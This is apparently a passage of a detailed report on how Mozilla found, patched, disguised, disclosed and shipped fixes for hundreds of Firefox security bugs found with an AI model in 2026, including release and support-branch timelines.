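| Table layout | ESR 115 | Fuzzers missed it "for years" |
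| Object element | ESR 115 | None |
| Colour picker | ESR 115 | None |
| IndexedDB | ESR 115 | None |
| WebAssembly compiler | ESR 140 | Came from a change made for Firefox 137 |
| DNS parsing | ESR 140 | None |
| WebTransport | ESR 140 | None |
| JavaScript messages (NaN) | Firefox 148 or earlier, but no support release | Came from the new serializer of 2025 |

Mozilla's *Heap use-after-free in nsObjectLoadingContent::UnloadObject* lists fixes for the object element flaw in both support branches. The record for CVE-2026-5731 includes the IndexedDB, table and legend element flaws, so Mozilla fixed the IndexedDB flaw in Firefox 149.0.2, although its low bug number might suggest 149. Another rollup in that release, *CVE-2026-5734* (2026), lists the DNS flaw. The wallpaper and RLBox flaws are not in any of the April rollups, so these lists give no date for them.

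Because the WebAssembly flaw is present in ESR 140, the method dates it to June 2025 or earlier. It first appeared in Firefox 137, released in April 2025, so the estimate is only a couple of months off. For the XSLT flaw, the method gives a minimum age of less than three years, but the real age is about 20. The method can't distinguish a bug from 2023 from one that is decades old, because Mozilla no longer maintains any branch older than ESR 115.

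### Why fuzzing missed them

Fuzzers had been testing Firefox throughout this time. In its April post, Mozilla described fuzzing as quite fruitful in practice but said coverage is uneven because some parts of the code are harder to fuzz. The samples suggest several reasons why fuzzing could miss a bug.

One reason is that many bugs need a rare combination of features. Suppose a flaw appears only when three unrelated features are used together, and a fuzzer includes each of them in one out of every thousand pages it generates. All three will appear together in about one page in a billion. At ten pages a second, a single machine would take about three years to generate such a page, and the features might still interact in the wrong order. The legend flaw was this kind of bug, since it involved several distant parts of the browser.

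Many fuzzers improve on random testing by keeping any input that runs new code and changing it further. This helps much less with combinations of features whose code the fuzzer has already run separately. Combining them may not run any new code, so nothing indicates that the fuzzer is getting closer to a bug.

The table flaw is a simple example, with a test case that Mozilla describes as extremely small. Firefox capped the number of rows a cell could span in ordinary cases but missed one special case, and the mistake had no effect unless the number was extremely large. A fuzzer could therefore run both the cap and the special case many times without causing the overflow.

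Other bugs depend on conditions that automated tests rarely create. For example, a fuzzer that only generates pages will never select a colour in the colour picker. To reach the DNS flaw, a test had to simulate a malicious server as well as run the browser. Engineers can build tools for these situations, but they first have to decide which ones are worth the effort.

Races between processes are even harder to find, because the same input may cause a fault only once in thousands of runs. If the fault doesn't happen again, engineers may have too little information to find its cause. A fuzzer looking for sandbox escapes also has to imitate a content process that an attacker has taken over, and many of its random messages will fail basic checks before they reach the code it is meant to test. Mozilla says it has had some success with new techniques for fuzzing the sandbox boundary.

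Some flaws don't produce anything a fuzzer can detect. Finding the wallpaper flaw took reasoning about which pictures the parent process should trust, because a harmless picture decodes in that process without any error. The WebAssembly flaw could also go unnoticed, because a program that reads leftover data from uninitialised memory may calculate the wrong result and keep running, and AddressSanitizer doesn't check for such reads. Mozilla says its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed this code extensively, yet the flaw lasted about a year.

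The model still has to find the mistake, but it avoids some of these problems because it starts from the code and can write a test that creates the necessary conditions, even if that combination would rarely occur by chance.

### Why people missed them

People can read code in the same way, and Mozilla says this is largely how elite researchers find bugs that fuzzers can't. But it is slow, and few people are good enough at it. Firefox contains decades of C++, so nobody could read all of it with the attention a security audit needs. Developers review each change before it becomes part of Firefox, but they concentrate on the new lines and may never look again at an old function that seems to work.

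Careful reviewers can also miss a mistake because each piece of code looks reasonable by itself. In the re-entrancy bugs, one function saved a memory address and another, apparently unrelated, ran a script or freed memory. To spot the bug, a reviewer would have to know that the second function could run in the middle of the first, perhaps called through several other functions in different parts of the browser.

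In the form for CVE-2026-24869, the developer wrote that comments in the code already pointed out the problem, but that the team hadn't realised the code still handled it incorrectly. A reviewer who read those comments might well have assumed someone had dealt with it.

Mozilla believes an elite human researcher could have found every bug, though this is hard to test. If so, the bugs survived because skilled people didn't have time to look in the right places.

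A bug can last 20 years because it is very subtle or because nobody reads the code it is in, so its age doesn't show how hard it was to find. The 20-year-old bug was in XSLT, a feature few websites use today, and Mozilla found several other sec-high flaws there. That many serious bugs in one feature suggests that the code had been neglected, and that people might have found at least some of them much earlier if they had looked.

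## How were the fixes written and kept confidential?

Once the harness had confirmed a bug, Mozilla handled it much like any other security report. Its developers had to repair the flaw in public source code, often before users could install the fix, without helping attackers find it. Two public Mozilla guides, *Fixing Security Bugs* and *Security Bug Approval Process*, explain how they do this. Mozilla has since rewritten parts of both, and the versions in the Firefox 149 source code are the closest to the rules its developers followed at the time.

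### From report to release

A security report in Bugzilla starts out restricted. People without access can see its number, but not its title, comments, reporter or assignee. Developers have to treat the bug as sec-critical until engineers rate its severity. If nobody knows when the flaw appeared, developers assume that every supported version needs the fix. Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle* sets a goal of fixing sec-high bugs within six weeks. Outside researchers commonly publish their findings after 60 days, and Mozilla needs some of that time for testing and release.

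The assigned developer writes a patch and, where possible, tests it on their own computer. Anyone can see what developers send to Try, Mozilla's shared testing service, so developers must never upload the test case that triggers the flaw. Another developer then reviews the patch.

Under the rules in Firefox 149's source, developers could add fixes for sec-moderate and sec-low bugs without further permission. A sec-high fix needed approval from the security team, unless the flaw had been introduced recently and had reached only Nightly, the daily test version of Firefox. All three rollups in Firefox 150 list Firefox 149 as affected, so presumably that exception applied to none of the 271 and all 180 rated sec-high needed approval.

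To get approval for a patch, a developer fills in a form, stating, among other things, how easily someone could work out the flaw from the patch and how likely the patch is to break something. The approvers can let the developer add the patch immediately, ask them to wait until closer to the release, or have them combine it with another change. Most often they let the developer add it whenever it is ready.

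The patch then goes to a staging branch called autoland. According to Mozilla's *Frontend Code Review Best Practices*, engineers called sheriffs merge it into the main code once the automated tests pass. That code could take weeks to reach users in a release, so developers often request an uplift, which applies the patch to a branch closer to release.

A single fix can go into several branches. Mozilla's *IndexedDB heap use-after-free in [@ FileInfo::UpdateReferences]* describes a flaw in which Firefox failed to reset a running count. Mozilla fixed it in the main code, which was then due to become Firefox 151, and in Firefox 150, Firefox 149, ESR 140 and ESR 115. This flaw is separate from the IndexedDB flaw in the May sample and is apparently not one of the 271.

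A developer requesting an uplift has to weigh the danger of the bug against the danger of changing a nearly finished version. About three years earlier, a developer asked to uplift a sec-high fix to Mozilla's beta version and the ESR of the time, and described the fix as low risk because the changes were straightforward. The next release was so close that the fix would have had to go directly into the release candidate, the build that Mozilla expects to ship.

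Going by the affected versions, 154 of the 316 bugs in Firefox 150's rollups needed fixes in the ordinary version and two support branches, 107 in the ordinary version and one support branch, and 55 in the ordinary version alone. If each bug needed its own patch on each affected branch, that is 731 patches, not counting any that failed and had to be redone.

### Who wrote the patches?

More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla wrote that others built the pipeline, sorted incoming bugs, tested the fixes and managed their release. It also said the volume meant long days for several months. If the figure covers all 423 security bugs fixed in April, the average is about four per person. The bugs were probably divided very unevenly, because a fix usually needs someone who knows that part of the browser, and some parts had many more bugs than others. According to Axios, Mozilla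 had already pulled in several engineering teams in February to check and fix Anthropic's first batch of bugs.

A language model also drafted patches. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) describes the process, based on a podcast interview with Grinstead. After a separate agent checks a finding, a patching agent proposes a fix. The harness applies it, rebuilds Firefox and runs the original test case again. If the crash no longer occurs, an engineer gets the patch as a draft.

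A passing test is limited evidence that a bug is fixed, because a patch can stop one test case from crashing while leaving another route to the same fault, or the same mistake in a neighbouring function. In one case that Grinstead described to Vo, the model's patch passed its test and was correct for the place it changed, but an experienced engineer recognised the same validation problem in several related places and broadened the patch to fix those too.

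For this reason, people still review every fix. *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, the podcast episode's page on Lenny's Newsletter, lists why AI-generated patches can't ship on their own as one of the episode's topics. Under Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy*, the person who submits a patch is responsible for it, whatever tools they used, and should be able to explain every change.

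The policy also forbids contributors from putting security-sensitive information into prompts for external AI tools. It doesn't specify how the rule applies to Mozilla's own harness, which used Anthropic's models to find and describe hundreds of unfixed vulnerabilities. Presumably Mozilla's arrangement with Anthropic covered this use.

Mythos Preview probably helped with some of the patches, but Mozilla hasn't said how many began as a model's draft or how much engineers changed those drafts. The model therefore shouldn't be credited with fixing the 271 bugs.

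### The main kinds of repair

The xark.es inventory of commits contains several recurring kinds of repair. The bugs in Mozilla's May sample illustrate what each kind prevents, although Mozilla may have fixed those particular bugs differently.

Many patches add a strong reference. A plain pointer records where an object is but doesn't keep the object in memory. A strong reference adds one to the object's reference count, so Firefox can't free the object until the function using it has finished. This suits re-entrancy bugs such as the one in the colour picker, where Firefox freed a callback that was still running. The web page's script can still run partway through the function, but it can no longer make Firefox free the object the function is using. The script may still change the object, so the function sometimes needs another check before it continues.

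A strong reference would not help with the XSLT flaw, where the pointer led to an entry in a hash table that moved all its entries when it grew. Keeping the table alive doesn't keep the entry in the same place. In such cases developers can copy the value they need before any other code can run, so the function doesn't depend on where the original is or whether it still exists. Copying takes a little time and memory, which may be why the original developers preferred a pointer.

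Other patches check sizes or check data from another process. In the table flaw, Firefox limited the number of rows a cell could span but didn't apply the limit to a number it calculated later. Checking the final number just before storing it enforces the limit however the number was calculated. Similarly, to prevent a buffer over-read like the one in the DNS code, the program has to compare the length it is about to read with the amount of valid data it has.

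Only the parent process's IPC checks protect against a compromised content process, which can skip its own. For the NaN flaw, the parent process could convert every incoming NaN to the ordinary NaN value.

Locks deal with race conditions between threads, which are parts of one program that run at the same time and share memory. One thread may check that an object exists, and another may free it just before the first uses it. If both threads need the same lock, the second must wait until the first has finished both the check and the use. But a lock in the wrong place can slow the browser down or leave two threads waiting for each other forever, so these patches need careful testing. Locks also can't control the order in which a compromised content process sends its messages.

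Some fixes update third-party libraries. Ideally, the library's developers also fix the flaw in their own version. Otherwise Mozilla has to reapply its patch whenever it takes a new version, and other programs that use the library stay vulnerable. But an update can bring in many unrelated changes, and the library's public fix may reveal the flaw before Firefox users receive the fix.

The most thorough repair is to delete the code. Mozilla removed the moz-gio protocol, which let Firefox on Linux open files and network locations through GIO, a library associated with the GNOME desktop. Removing the protocol also eliminated any undiscovered flaws, which a patch would have left in place, and developers no longer have to maintain it. Mozilla can do this only with features that few people need, which rules it out for most of the browser.

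Several of these repairs are easy to recognise. Mozilla's developers traditionally use the name "kungFuDeathGrip" for a variable that exists only to keep an object alive. Mozilla's approval guide lists it, along with bounds checks, as something that makes a patch an obvious security fix.

### Why the commit messages say so little

Firefox is open source, so anyone can watch changes enter its code. Mozilla knows of some cases where outsiders did this to identify security patches, and suspects others. An attacker who recognises a fix before its release may be able to exploit the flaw against everyone using the standard release of Firefox.

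Many of the commit messages in the inventory therefore consist of little more than a bug number. Mozilla normally encourages detailed messages, which explain a change to whoever has to maintain the code later. For a security fix, however, it tells developers to put the explanation in the restricted bug report, which will eventually become public. The commit message and any comments in the code must not mention security, the type of flaw, the affected versions or the name of the person who approved the patch.

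If the patch itself is too revealing, as a one-line fix can be, developers may combine it with ordinary work in the same area or present it as a performance improvement. In that case, they should also leave out the bug number. Mozilla acknowledges that it can't rely on these measures, but hopes they will give it a little more time.

Even a bare bug number can suggest that a commit fixes a security bug, because anyone can look it up in Bugzilla and see whether access is refused. An attacker could use this to list likely security fixes without understanding any of the code. The list would not show which flaws were worth exploiting, and in April 2026 it would have been exceptionally long, which may have made each fix harder to single out. That protection is weaker against an attacker who can have a language model examine every patch.

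Tests are more revealing than messages, because a good test shows exactly how to trigger the flaw. Under the older rules, developers kept tests out of the public code until the fixed release had been available for at least four weeks, which for Firefox 150 meant 19 May at the earliest. Some of the fixes looked like mere hardening partly because their tests were missing.

### The commits around 2 April

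The commits in the inventory cluster around 2 April, five days before Firefox 149.0.2 came out and 19 days before Firefox 150. Commit dates record when patches entered the code, not when developers wrote them. The timing suggests that Mozilla was working through a large backlog under pressure from both releases, but developers may have finished many of the patches earlier and waited for approval, or a release manager may have copied a batch of finished fixes to another branch on the same day.

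If a bug was fixed on 2 April but the fix was released only in Firefox 150, attackers had almost three weeks to study the patch. Xiao and colleagues' experiments with Firefox patches suggest this could have been long enough to build some exploits, though Mythos Preview was not generally available at the time.

The inventory also includes reverted patches, which Mozilla added and then removed. Reverts are common at Mozilla even in normal times, so they don't necessarily indicate haste. In the first half of 2019, Mozilla's automated tests caught 1,228 regressions, almost seven a day, and Mozilla removed the change responsible about 99% of the time. A patch that correctly repairs a flaw can still be reverted because it breaks an unrelated test or doesn't compile on one operating system.

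Reverting a security patch is especially risky because the flaw returns to the code until someone adds a working version, while the public history still shows the attempted repair. Judging whether Mozilla was unusually hasty in April would require knowing the share of security patches it reverted in earlier months, not just a raw count of reverts.

### How Mozilla changed its rules

Within a few months, Mozilla had largely given up on disguising its patches as a main defence. Its *Security Bug Approval Process* still had the old rules on 3 April but had new ones by 18 July. The table compares the rules in Firefox 149's source with the current ones in that document and Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*.

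| Matter | Rules in Firefox 149's source | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Keep attackers from recognising a fix before its release | Release fixes as quickly as possible |
| Fixes that need approval | Most sec-high fixes | Fixes for parent-process flaws that a content process can trigger |
| Tests | Always add them later | Add them later if the flaw is unusually hard to work out or trigger |
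| Commit messages | No mention of security | No mention of security |

Mozilla's reason is that AI tools can now analyse most fixes without human help, find the underlying flaw, work out how to trigger it, and in many cases start developing an exploit. Hiding a test achieves little if a model can write another one from the patch. The delays and paperwork still take up developers' time and make users wait longer for the fix.

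Workload may have been another reason for the change, though Mozilla doesn't say so. The older rules list two current approvers, and Firefox 150 alone probably required approval for at least 180 fixes. Under the new rules, a fix for a sec-high bug that affects only a content process doesn't need approval. Mozilla still requires approval for sandbox escapes, which are often the harder part of an attack to obtain.

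Although the new rules are more open in some respects, Mozilla now asks developers to discuss risky code patterns in separate entries rather than in reports filed by outsiders. Models are very good at using descriptions of such patterns to find more bugs.

Mozilla moved Firefox to a shorter release cycle in September, which reduces the time between a patch becoming public and shipping in a finished version. This only helps people who install updates promptly.

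### When do the reports become public?

Mozilla usually makes a security report public six months and a couple of releases after the fix. On 7 May it made twelve public, some of them no more than a few weeks after the fix. Four of the twelve describe flaws fixed in Firefox 150, which had been out for 16 days, less than the four weeks for which Mozilla was then holding back tests. Mozilla called the early disclosure a calculated decision, citing the extraordinary interest in the subject and the urgent need for other software projects to act.

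The reports made Mozilla's claims much easier to believe, since outsiders could read about specific flaws for the first time. They also gave attackers detailed descriptions of bugs that some users had not yet patched. Mozilla limited the danger by making only twelve reports public, several of which described bugs that would be useful to attackers only in combination with a second flaw.

By the usual schedule, the reports on the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 were due to become public around 21 October. But the schedule is flexible, and the report on the other IndexedDB flaw was already public in July, about three months after its fix. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) gives a different criterion, whether most users have received the update. Braun and Kerschbaumer repeated this criterion in November and warned that some of the bugs they linked to might still be restricted.

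Neither newsletter gives the number of reports made public since May, and Mozilla had not published a count by early December. Anyone can look up the 316 bug numbers in Bugzilla to see which reports are public. Even if all of them were public, that might not identify the 271 vulnerabilities.

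## Which releases delivered the fixes?

Mozilla delivered all 271 fixes to users of the ordinary version of Firefox in a single update, Firefox 150, on 21 April 2026. Mozilla announced the number that day, and the security advisory for the release is MFSA 2026-30. In a May post, Mozilla added that Firefox 149.0.2, 150.0.1 and 150.0.2 had included fixes for other bugs found with Mythos Preview. These are point releases, which are small updates between main versions.

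| Firefox release | Date | Advisory | Rollup CVEs | Matching ESR versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149.0.2 | 7 April | MFSA 2026-25 | CVE-2026-5731, CVE-2026-5734, CVE-2026-5735 | 140.9.1 and 115.34.1 |
| 150 | 21 April | MFSA 2026-30 | CVE-2026-6784, CVE-2026-6785, CVE-2026-6786 | 140.10 (MFSA 2026-32) and 115.35 (MFSA 2026-31) |
| 150.0.1 | 28 April | MFSA 2026-35 | CVE-2026-7322, CVE-2026-7323, CVE-2026-7324 | 140.10.1 (MFSA 2026-36) and 115.35.1 (MFSA 2026-37) |
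| 150.0.2 | 7 May | MFSA 2026-40 | CVE-2026-8092, CVE-2026-8093 | 140.10.2 (MFSA 2026-41) and 115.35.2 (MFSA 2026-42) |

Firefox 149.0.2 came out two weeks before the announcement, so users received fixes for some of the bugs the model found before Mozilla had published any results. Mozilla hasn't said how many of these fixes each point release contained. Its breakdown of April's bugs implies about 37 in 149.0.2 and 150.0.1 combined, excluding 150.0.2, which came out in May. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for 150.0.2 lists one individual flaw, a use-after-free in networking code, and two rollups covering an unstated number of bugs.

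Mozilla rated only one rollup in the table critical, CVE-2026-7322. This may be because the key on its advisory index defines "critical" by what an attacker could do, not by whether the flaw is public.

### Which products received which rollups?

Mozilla grouped the bugs it found itself into rollups in much the same way for each release. Firefox 149.0.2, 150 and 150.0.1 each have one rollup for both support branches and the current version, one for ESR 140 and the current version, and one for the current version alone. Firefox 150.0.2 has no rollup for just ESR 140 and the current version. Its CVE-2026-8092 covers both support branches and the current version, and CVE-2026-8093 covers only the current version.

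Thunderbird shares much of Firefox's code and therefore many of its bugs. Like Firefox, it has an ordinary version and a support version, and Mozilla updated both on 21 April. The table shows what each product received that day. Mozilla's May post gives 154 bugs for CVE-2026-6784 and 55 for CVE-2026-6785, but the two rollups' bug lists show that these figures are swapped, so the counts here come from the lists. The last column gives a range for the support versions because 45 of the 316 bugs in the rollups did not come from Mythos Preview, and Mozilla hasn't said which rollups they are in.

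| Product | Advisory | Rollups | Bugs in those rollups | How many of the 271 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | MFSA 2026-30 | All three | 316 | 271 |
| Thunderbird 150 | MFSA 2026-33 | All three | 316 | 271 |
| Firefox ESR 140.10 | MFSA 2026-32 | CVE-2026-6785, CVE-2026-6786 | 261 | 216 to 261 |
| Thunderbird 140.10 | MFSA 2026-34 | CVE-2026-6785, CVE-2026-6786 | 261 | 216 to 261 |
| Firefox ESR 115.35 | MFSA 2026-31 | CVE-2026-6785 | 154 | 109 to 154 |

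The Thunderbird lists are nearly identical to the Firefox ones. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Thunderbird 150 leaves out only a flaw in Firefox for Android, and Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Thunderbird 140.10 has the same 25 entries as the one for ESR 140.10.

Thunderbird users probably faced much less risk than the matching lists suggest. According to both advisories, these flaws generally can't be exploited through email because Thunderbird disables scripting when someone reads a message. Without scripts, an attacker can't trigger most of the re-entrancy bugs among Mozilla's samples. The flaws could still pose a risk where Thunderbird behaves like a browser.

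Thunderbird's point releases also came slightly later than Firefox's. Thunderbird 150.0.1 came out on 30 April, two days after the Firefox update (Mozilla, 2026), and 150.0.2 came out on 8 May, one day after Firefox's (Mozilla, 2026).

### What did ESR users miss?

Users of the extended support releases (ESR) did not receive all 271 fixes on 21 April. Going by the bug lists, between 10 and 55 of the fixes were in CVE-2026-6784, which covers only Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150. ESR 115 users also did not get the fixes in CVE-2026-6786, so they missed between 117 and 162 of the 271.

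A support release that lacks a fix wasn't necessarily exposed to the flaw. It may never have had the bug, Mozilla may have decided that a minor bug wasn't worth fixing in old code, or the fix may not have been ready for that branch. The rollups don't show which reason applies.

The flaws reported by outsiders give some idea of the mix, since each has its own entry. ESR 140.10 fixed all nine that Mozilla (2026) rated high, but Mozilla's (2026) advisory for ESR 115.35 lists only five of them. Two of the missing four are in Web Codecs, which gives web pages direct access to the browser's audio and video encoders and decoders. Firefox first offered that feature in 2024, a year after the ESR 115 branch began, so these two flaws probably couldn't affect ESR 115. The other two are in WebRTC, which is much older, and the advisories don't explain why they are missing.

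If Mozilla treated the bugs it found itself the same way, it would have copied the fixes for nearly all the serious ones to ESR 140 whenever that branch was affected. The bugs left in CVE-2026-6784 would then be mostly recently introduced or minor, although at least one was neither.

### The late fix for CVE-2026-8091

The fix for CVE-2026-8091, the high-rated error in audio and video playback, reached users on three dates:

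- 21 April, in Firefox 150
- 28 April, in ESR 140.10.1
- 7 May, in ESR 115.35.2

ESR 140 users waited a week longer than users of the ordinary version, and ESR 115 users waited 16 days longer. ESR 115 also had an update on 28 April, 115.35.1, but Mozilla's (2026) advisory for it doesn't list the flaw. The first ESR 115 advisory to list it is the one for 115.35.2 (Mozilla, 2026).

Both support releases had this bug, so it was probably in Firefox by July 2023. On 21 April, however, it was still in CVE-2026-6784, and Mozilla's description of that rollup mentioned only Firefox 149 and Thunderbird 149, which implied that the support releases were safe. Mozilla hasn't explained the delay. Its developers may at first have thought the older branches were unaffected, or the patch may have needed more work to fit the older code.

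The sandbox escape CVE-2026-7321 was also grouped under CVE-2026-6784 at first. Mozilla lists it as fixed in ESR 140.10.1, a week after Firefox 150. It doesn't appear in the advisories for either of the next two ESR 115 updates.

Mozilla created each of these two identifiers on the day it released the last of the listed fixes. It may have waited to avoid describing a flaw while some users were still unprotected. If so, entries that Mozilla later adds to old advisories are a useful sign of a delayed fix. They would not reveal every case, because Mozilla could also copy a fix to a support release without giving it its own entry.

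Other delays involved flaws that outsiders had reported. On 12 May, Firefox 150.0.3 fixed two flaws in the JavaScript engine and a sandbox escape in the profile backup feature, all rated high severity (Mozilla, 2026). ESR 140.11 fixed them a week later (Mozilla, 2026). ESR 115.35 fixed CVE-2026-2781, an integer overflow in Firefox's encryption library that the advisories for Firefox 150 and ESR 140.10 don't list. Its CVE number is far lower than the others in the advisory, so Mozilla had probably fixed it in newer versions weeks or months earlier.

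Such gaps matter because a released fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. From 21 April, anyone could compare the source code of Firefox 149 and 150, look for changes that repaired a flaw, and check whether the support releases still had the old code. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview often turned Firefox patches into exploits, so a 16-day delay could be long enough for an attacker with a similar model to do the same.

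CVE-2026-8091 alone posed limited danger, since an attacker would normally also need a way out of the sandbox. According to the bug lists, ESR 140 received 261 of the 316 fixes on the same day as Firefox 150, so at most 55 can have reached it late.

### How Linux distributions passed on the fixes

On Windows and macOS, Firefox downloads updates directly from Mozilla. Many Linux distributions build their own Firefox packages, often from the support release, so their users have to wait for Mozilla to release a fix and then for the distribution to package it.

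On 29 April, eight days after Mozilla released ESR 140.10.0, AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2026:10767] Important* (2026) announced it for version 10 of AlmaLinux, a free operating system compatible with Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Mozilla had released ESR 140.10.1 the day before, so AlmaLinux's package was already out of date. It lacked the fixes for CVE-2026-7321 and CVE-2026-8091, which Firefox 150 users had received on 21 April.

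AlmaLinux's notice lists the same 25 CVEs as Mozilla's advisory for ESR 140.10, including the two rollups. The rollups appear as two lines about memory safety bugs, and the notice doesn't show that their lists contain 261 bug numbers. AlmaLinux generates these notices automatically from Red Hat's data and warns that nobody has checked them for errors.

Linux distributions' notices may not include changes that Mozilla later makes to an advisory. The security company Mondoo reproduces SUSE's description of its update to ESR 140.10.1, which covers four of the five CVEs in Mozilla's current advisory. It omits CVE-2026-8091, which had not yet been assigned when Mozilla released that version. Mondoo's copy of AlmaLinux's notice for the same fixes, *ALSA 2026:19588*, also omits it.

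Users who installed these packages presumably received the fix anyway, because ESR 140.10.1 included it. But companies often use software that checks for missing patches by CVE number. A tool that relied only on these notices couldn't determine whether a computer was protected against CVE-2026-8091.

Red Hat later moved to ESR 140.10.2. Mondoo's *RHSA 2026:20574* lists three CVEs for that update: the rollup CVE-2026-8092, the networking flaw from Firefox 150.0.2, and CVE-2026-8094, a WebRTC flaw. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for ESR 140.10.2 also lists the WebRTC flaw, but its advisory for Firefox 150.0.2 doesn't, so the current version either already had the fix or never had the bug.

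Ubuntu users depend less on this extra step. According to OMG! Ubuntu's *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September* (2026), they get Firefox as a Snap package or from Mozilla's own software repository.

### From monthly to fortnightly releases

In the spring, Mozilla released a main version every four weeks, with one scheduled point release in between. On 6 May, Meehan (2026) told Firefox's developers in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that finished fixes sometimes waited weeks to ship. Mozilla was already averaging more than one point release per cycle, but at unpredictable times. From Firefox 151, it would be able to issue a point release in each of the three weeks between main versions. The standards for copying a fix into a release stayed the same.

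Meehan, who works in release management, expected this to reduce unplanned updates. However, Firefox 152 had six point releases, twice the number of scheduled slots in a normal cycle.

Mozilla then shortened its release cycle from four weeks to two. Firefox 154, due on 18 August, was the last version on the old schedule, and Firefox 155 was to begin the new one on 1 September. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) says the change is meant to get bug fixes and finished features to users sooner and more predictably, and doesn't mention AI or the vulnerabilities found in April. Mozilla also told developers that the change was an experiment and that it would adjust the pace if necessary.

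Point releases have so far remained common under the new schedule, although Mozilla expected to need fewer of them. From 13 October to 24 November, Mozilla released Firefox 158, 159, 160 and 161 two weeks apart, with a point release containing security fixes in the middle of each interval. Firefox therefore had a security update on seven consecutive Tuesdays.

Mozilla updated the support releases alongside each main version and once more on 20 October, but not on 3 or 17 November, when it updated only the ordinary version. If any flaw fixed on those two dates also affected a support release, its users would have waited at least another week for the fix, as they did for CVE-2026-8091. The index doesn't show whether this happened.

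### How do recent updates compare with April's?

*Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities. That is about four times the 41 entries in the original advisory for Firefox 150, but less than half of the 354 bugs that Firefox 150 fixed. The two comparisons differ because Mozilla moved from rollups, which group several bugs in one entry, to separate entries. The 354 is the fairer comparison, assuming that each of the 167 entries is a single bug.

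Firefox 159 also had a shorter development cycle than Firefox 150, two weeks instead of four. Firefox 150 therefore averaged roughly 89 fixes a week and Firefox 159 roughly 84. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the point releases and many of April's fixes came from a backlog, but it doesn't support the idea that Mozilla had nearly run out of bugs to fix by October.

The number of vulnerabilities fixed fell to 76 in the release at the end of September, then more than doubled four weeks later in Firefox 159. The change in counting could explain part of that increase. Braun and Kerschbaumer described the new practice in November but did not say which release it began with.

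The severity ratings in Firefox 159 are very similar to April's. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of the 167 vulnerabilities as high, 52 as moderate, 7 as low and none as critical. The first three groups make up 65%, 31% and 4% of the total, compared with 66%, 30% and 4% of the 271. The 167 presumably include outside reports, so the two sets are not quite alike, but one would expect similar ratings if Mozilla were still finding most of its bugs with the same kind of search. Neither article says how many were found with a language model.

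Separate entries also show some details that the rollups hid. Security NEXT lists three high-rated flaws in Firefox 159, in the code for page navigation, forms and networking, that could let an attacker get around the sandbox. In April, Mozilla would have put most similar flaws found by its own staff in a rollup, where readers couldn't tell them from other memory errors.

Staff at OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, have reported Firefox flaws. Mozilla credits OpenAI's Preparedness team and Bill Demirkapi with reporting a use-after-free in the WebAssembly code, which it fixed in Firefox 150.0.3. In its advisory for ESR 140.14, Mozilla (2026) credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting another use-after-free in the same component. Mozilla does not say in either entry whether a model found the bug.

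### Which versions does Mozilla support now?

As of early December 2026, the current version is Firefox 161, which MDN's *Firefox 161 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) dates to 24 November. Mozilla released the support versions ESR 153.8 and ESR 115.46 the same day, as well as Thunderbird 161 and 153.8. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) gives 8 December as the planned date for Firefox 162. An update takes effect only after Firefox restarts, and *Firefox 161 Security Update* (Gonzales, 2026) explains how to check the version afterwards.

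Mozilla has apparently stopped supporting ESR 140. It released fixes in ESR 140.14 on 18 August, but no updates to that branch between 13 October and 24 November. The replacement, ESR 153, is based on Firefox code from July 2026, which already contained April's fixes. Anyone who moved from ESR 140 to ESR 153 therefore also received the fixes for CVE-2026-6784 that Mozilla had never copied to ESR 140.

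ESR 115 is different because its code dates from 2023. Mozilla maintains it mainly for people with old operating systems, such as Windows 7, that can't run newer versions of Firefox. The bug lists for Firefox 150's rollups contain 316 bugs, and 162 of them are missing from the list for ESR 115.35's rollup. According to the April and May advisories, Mozilla later fixed only one of those 162 in ESR 115, CVE-2026-8091. Most of the other 161 probably never affected ESR 115, but it is the only supported branch where any of them could remain.
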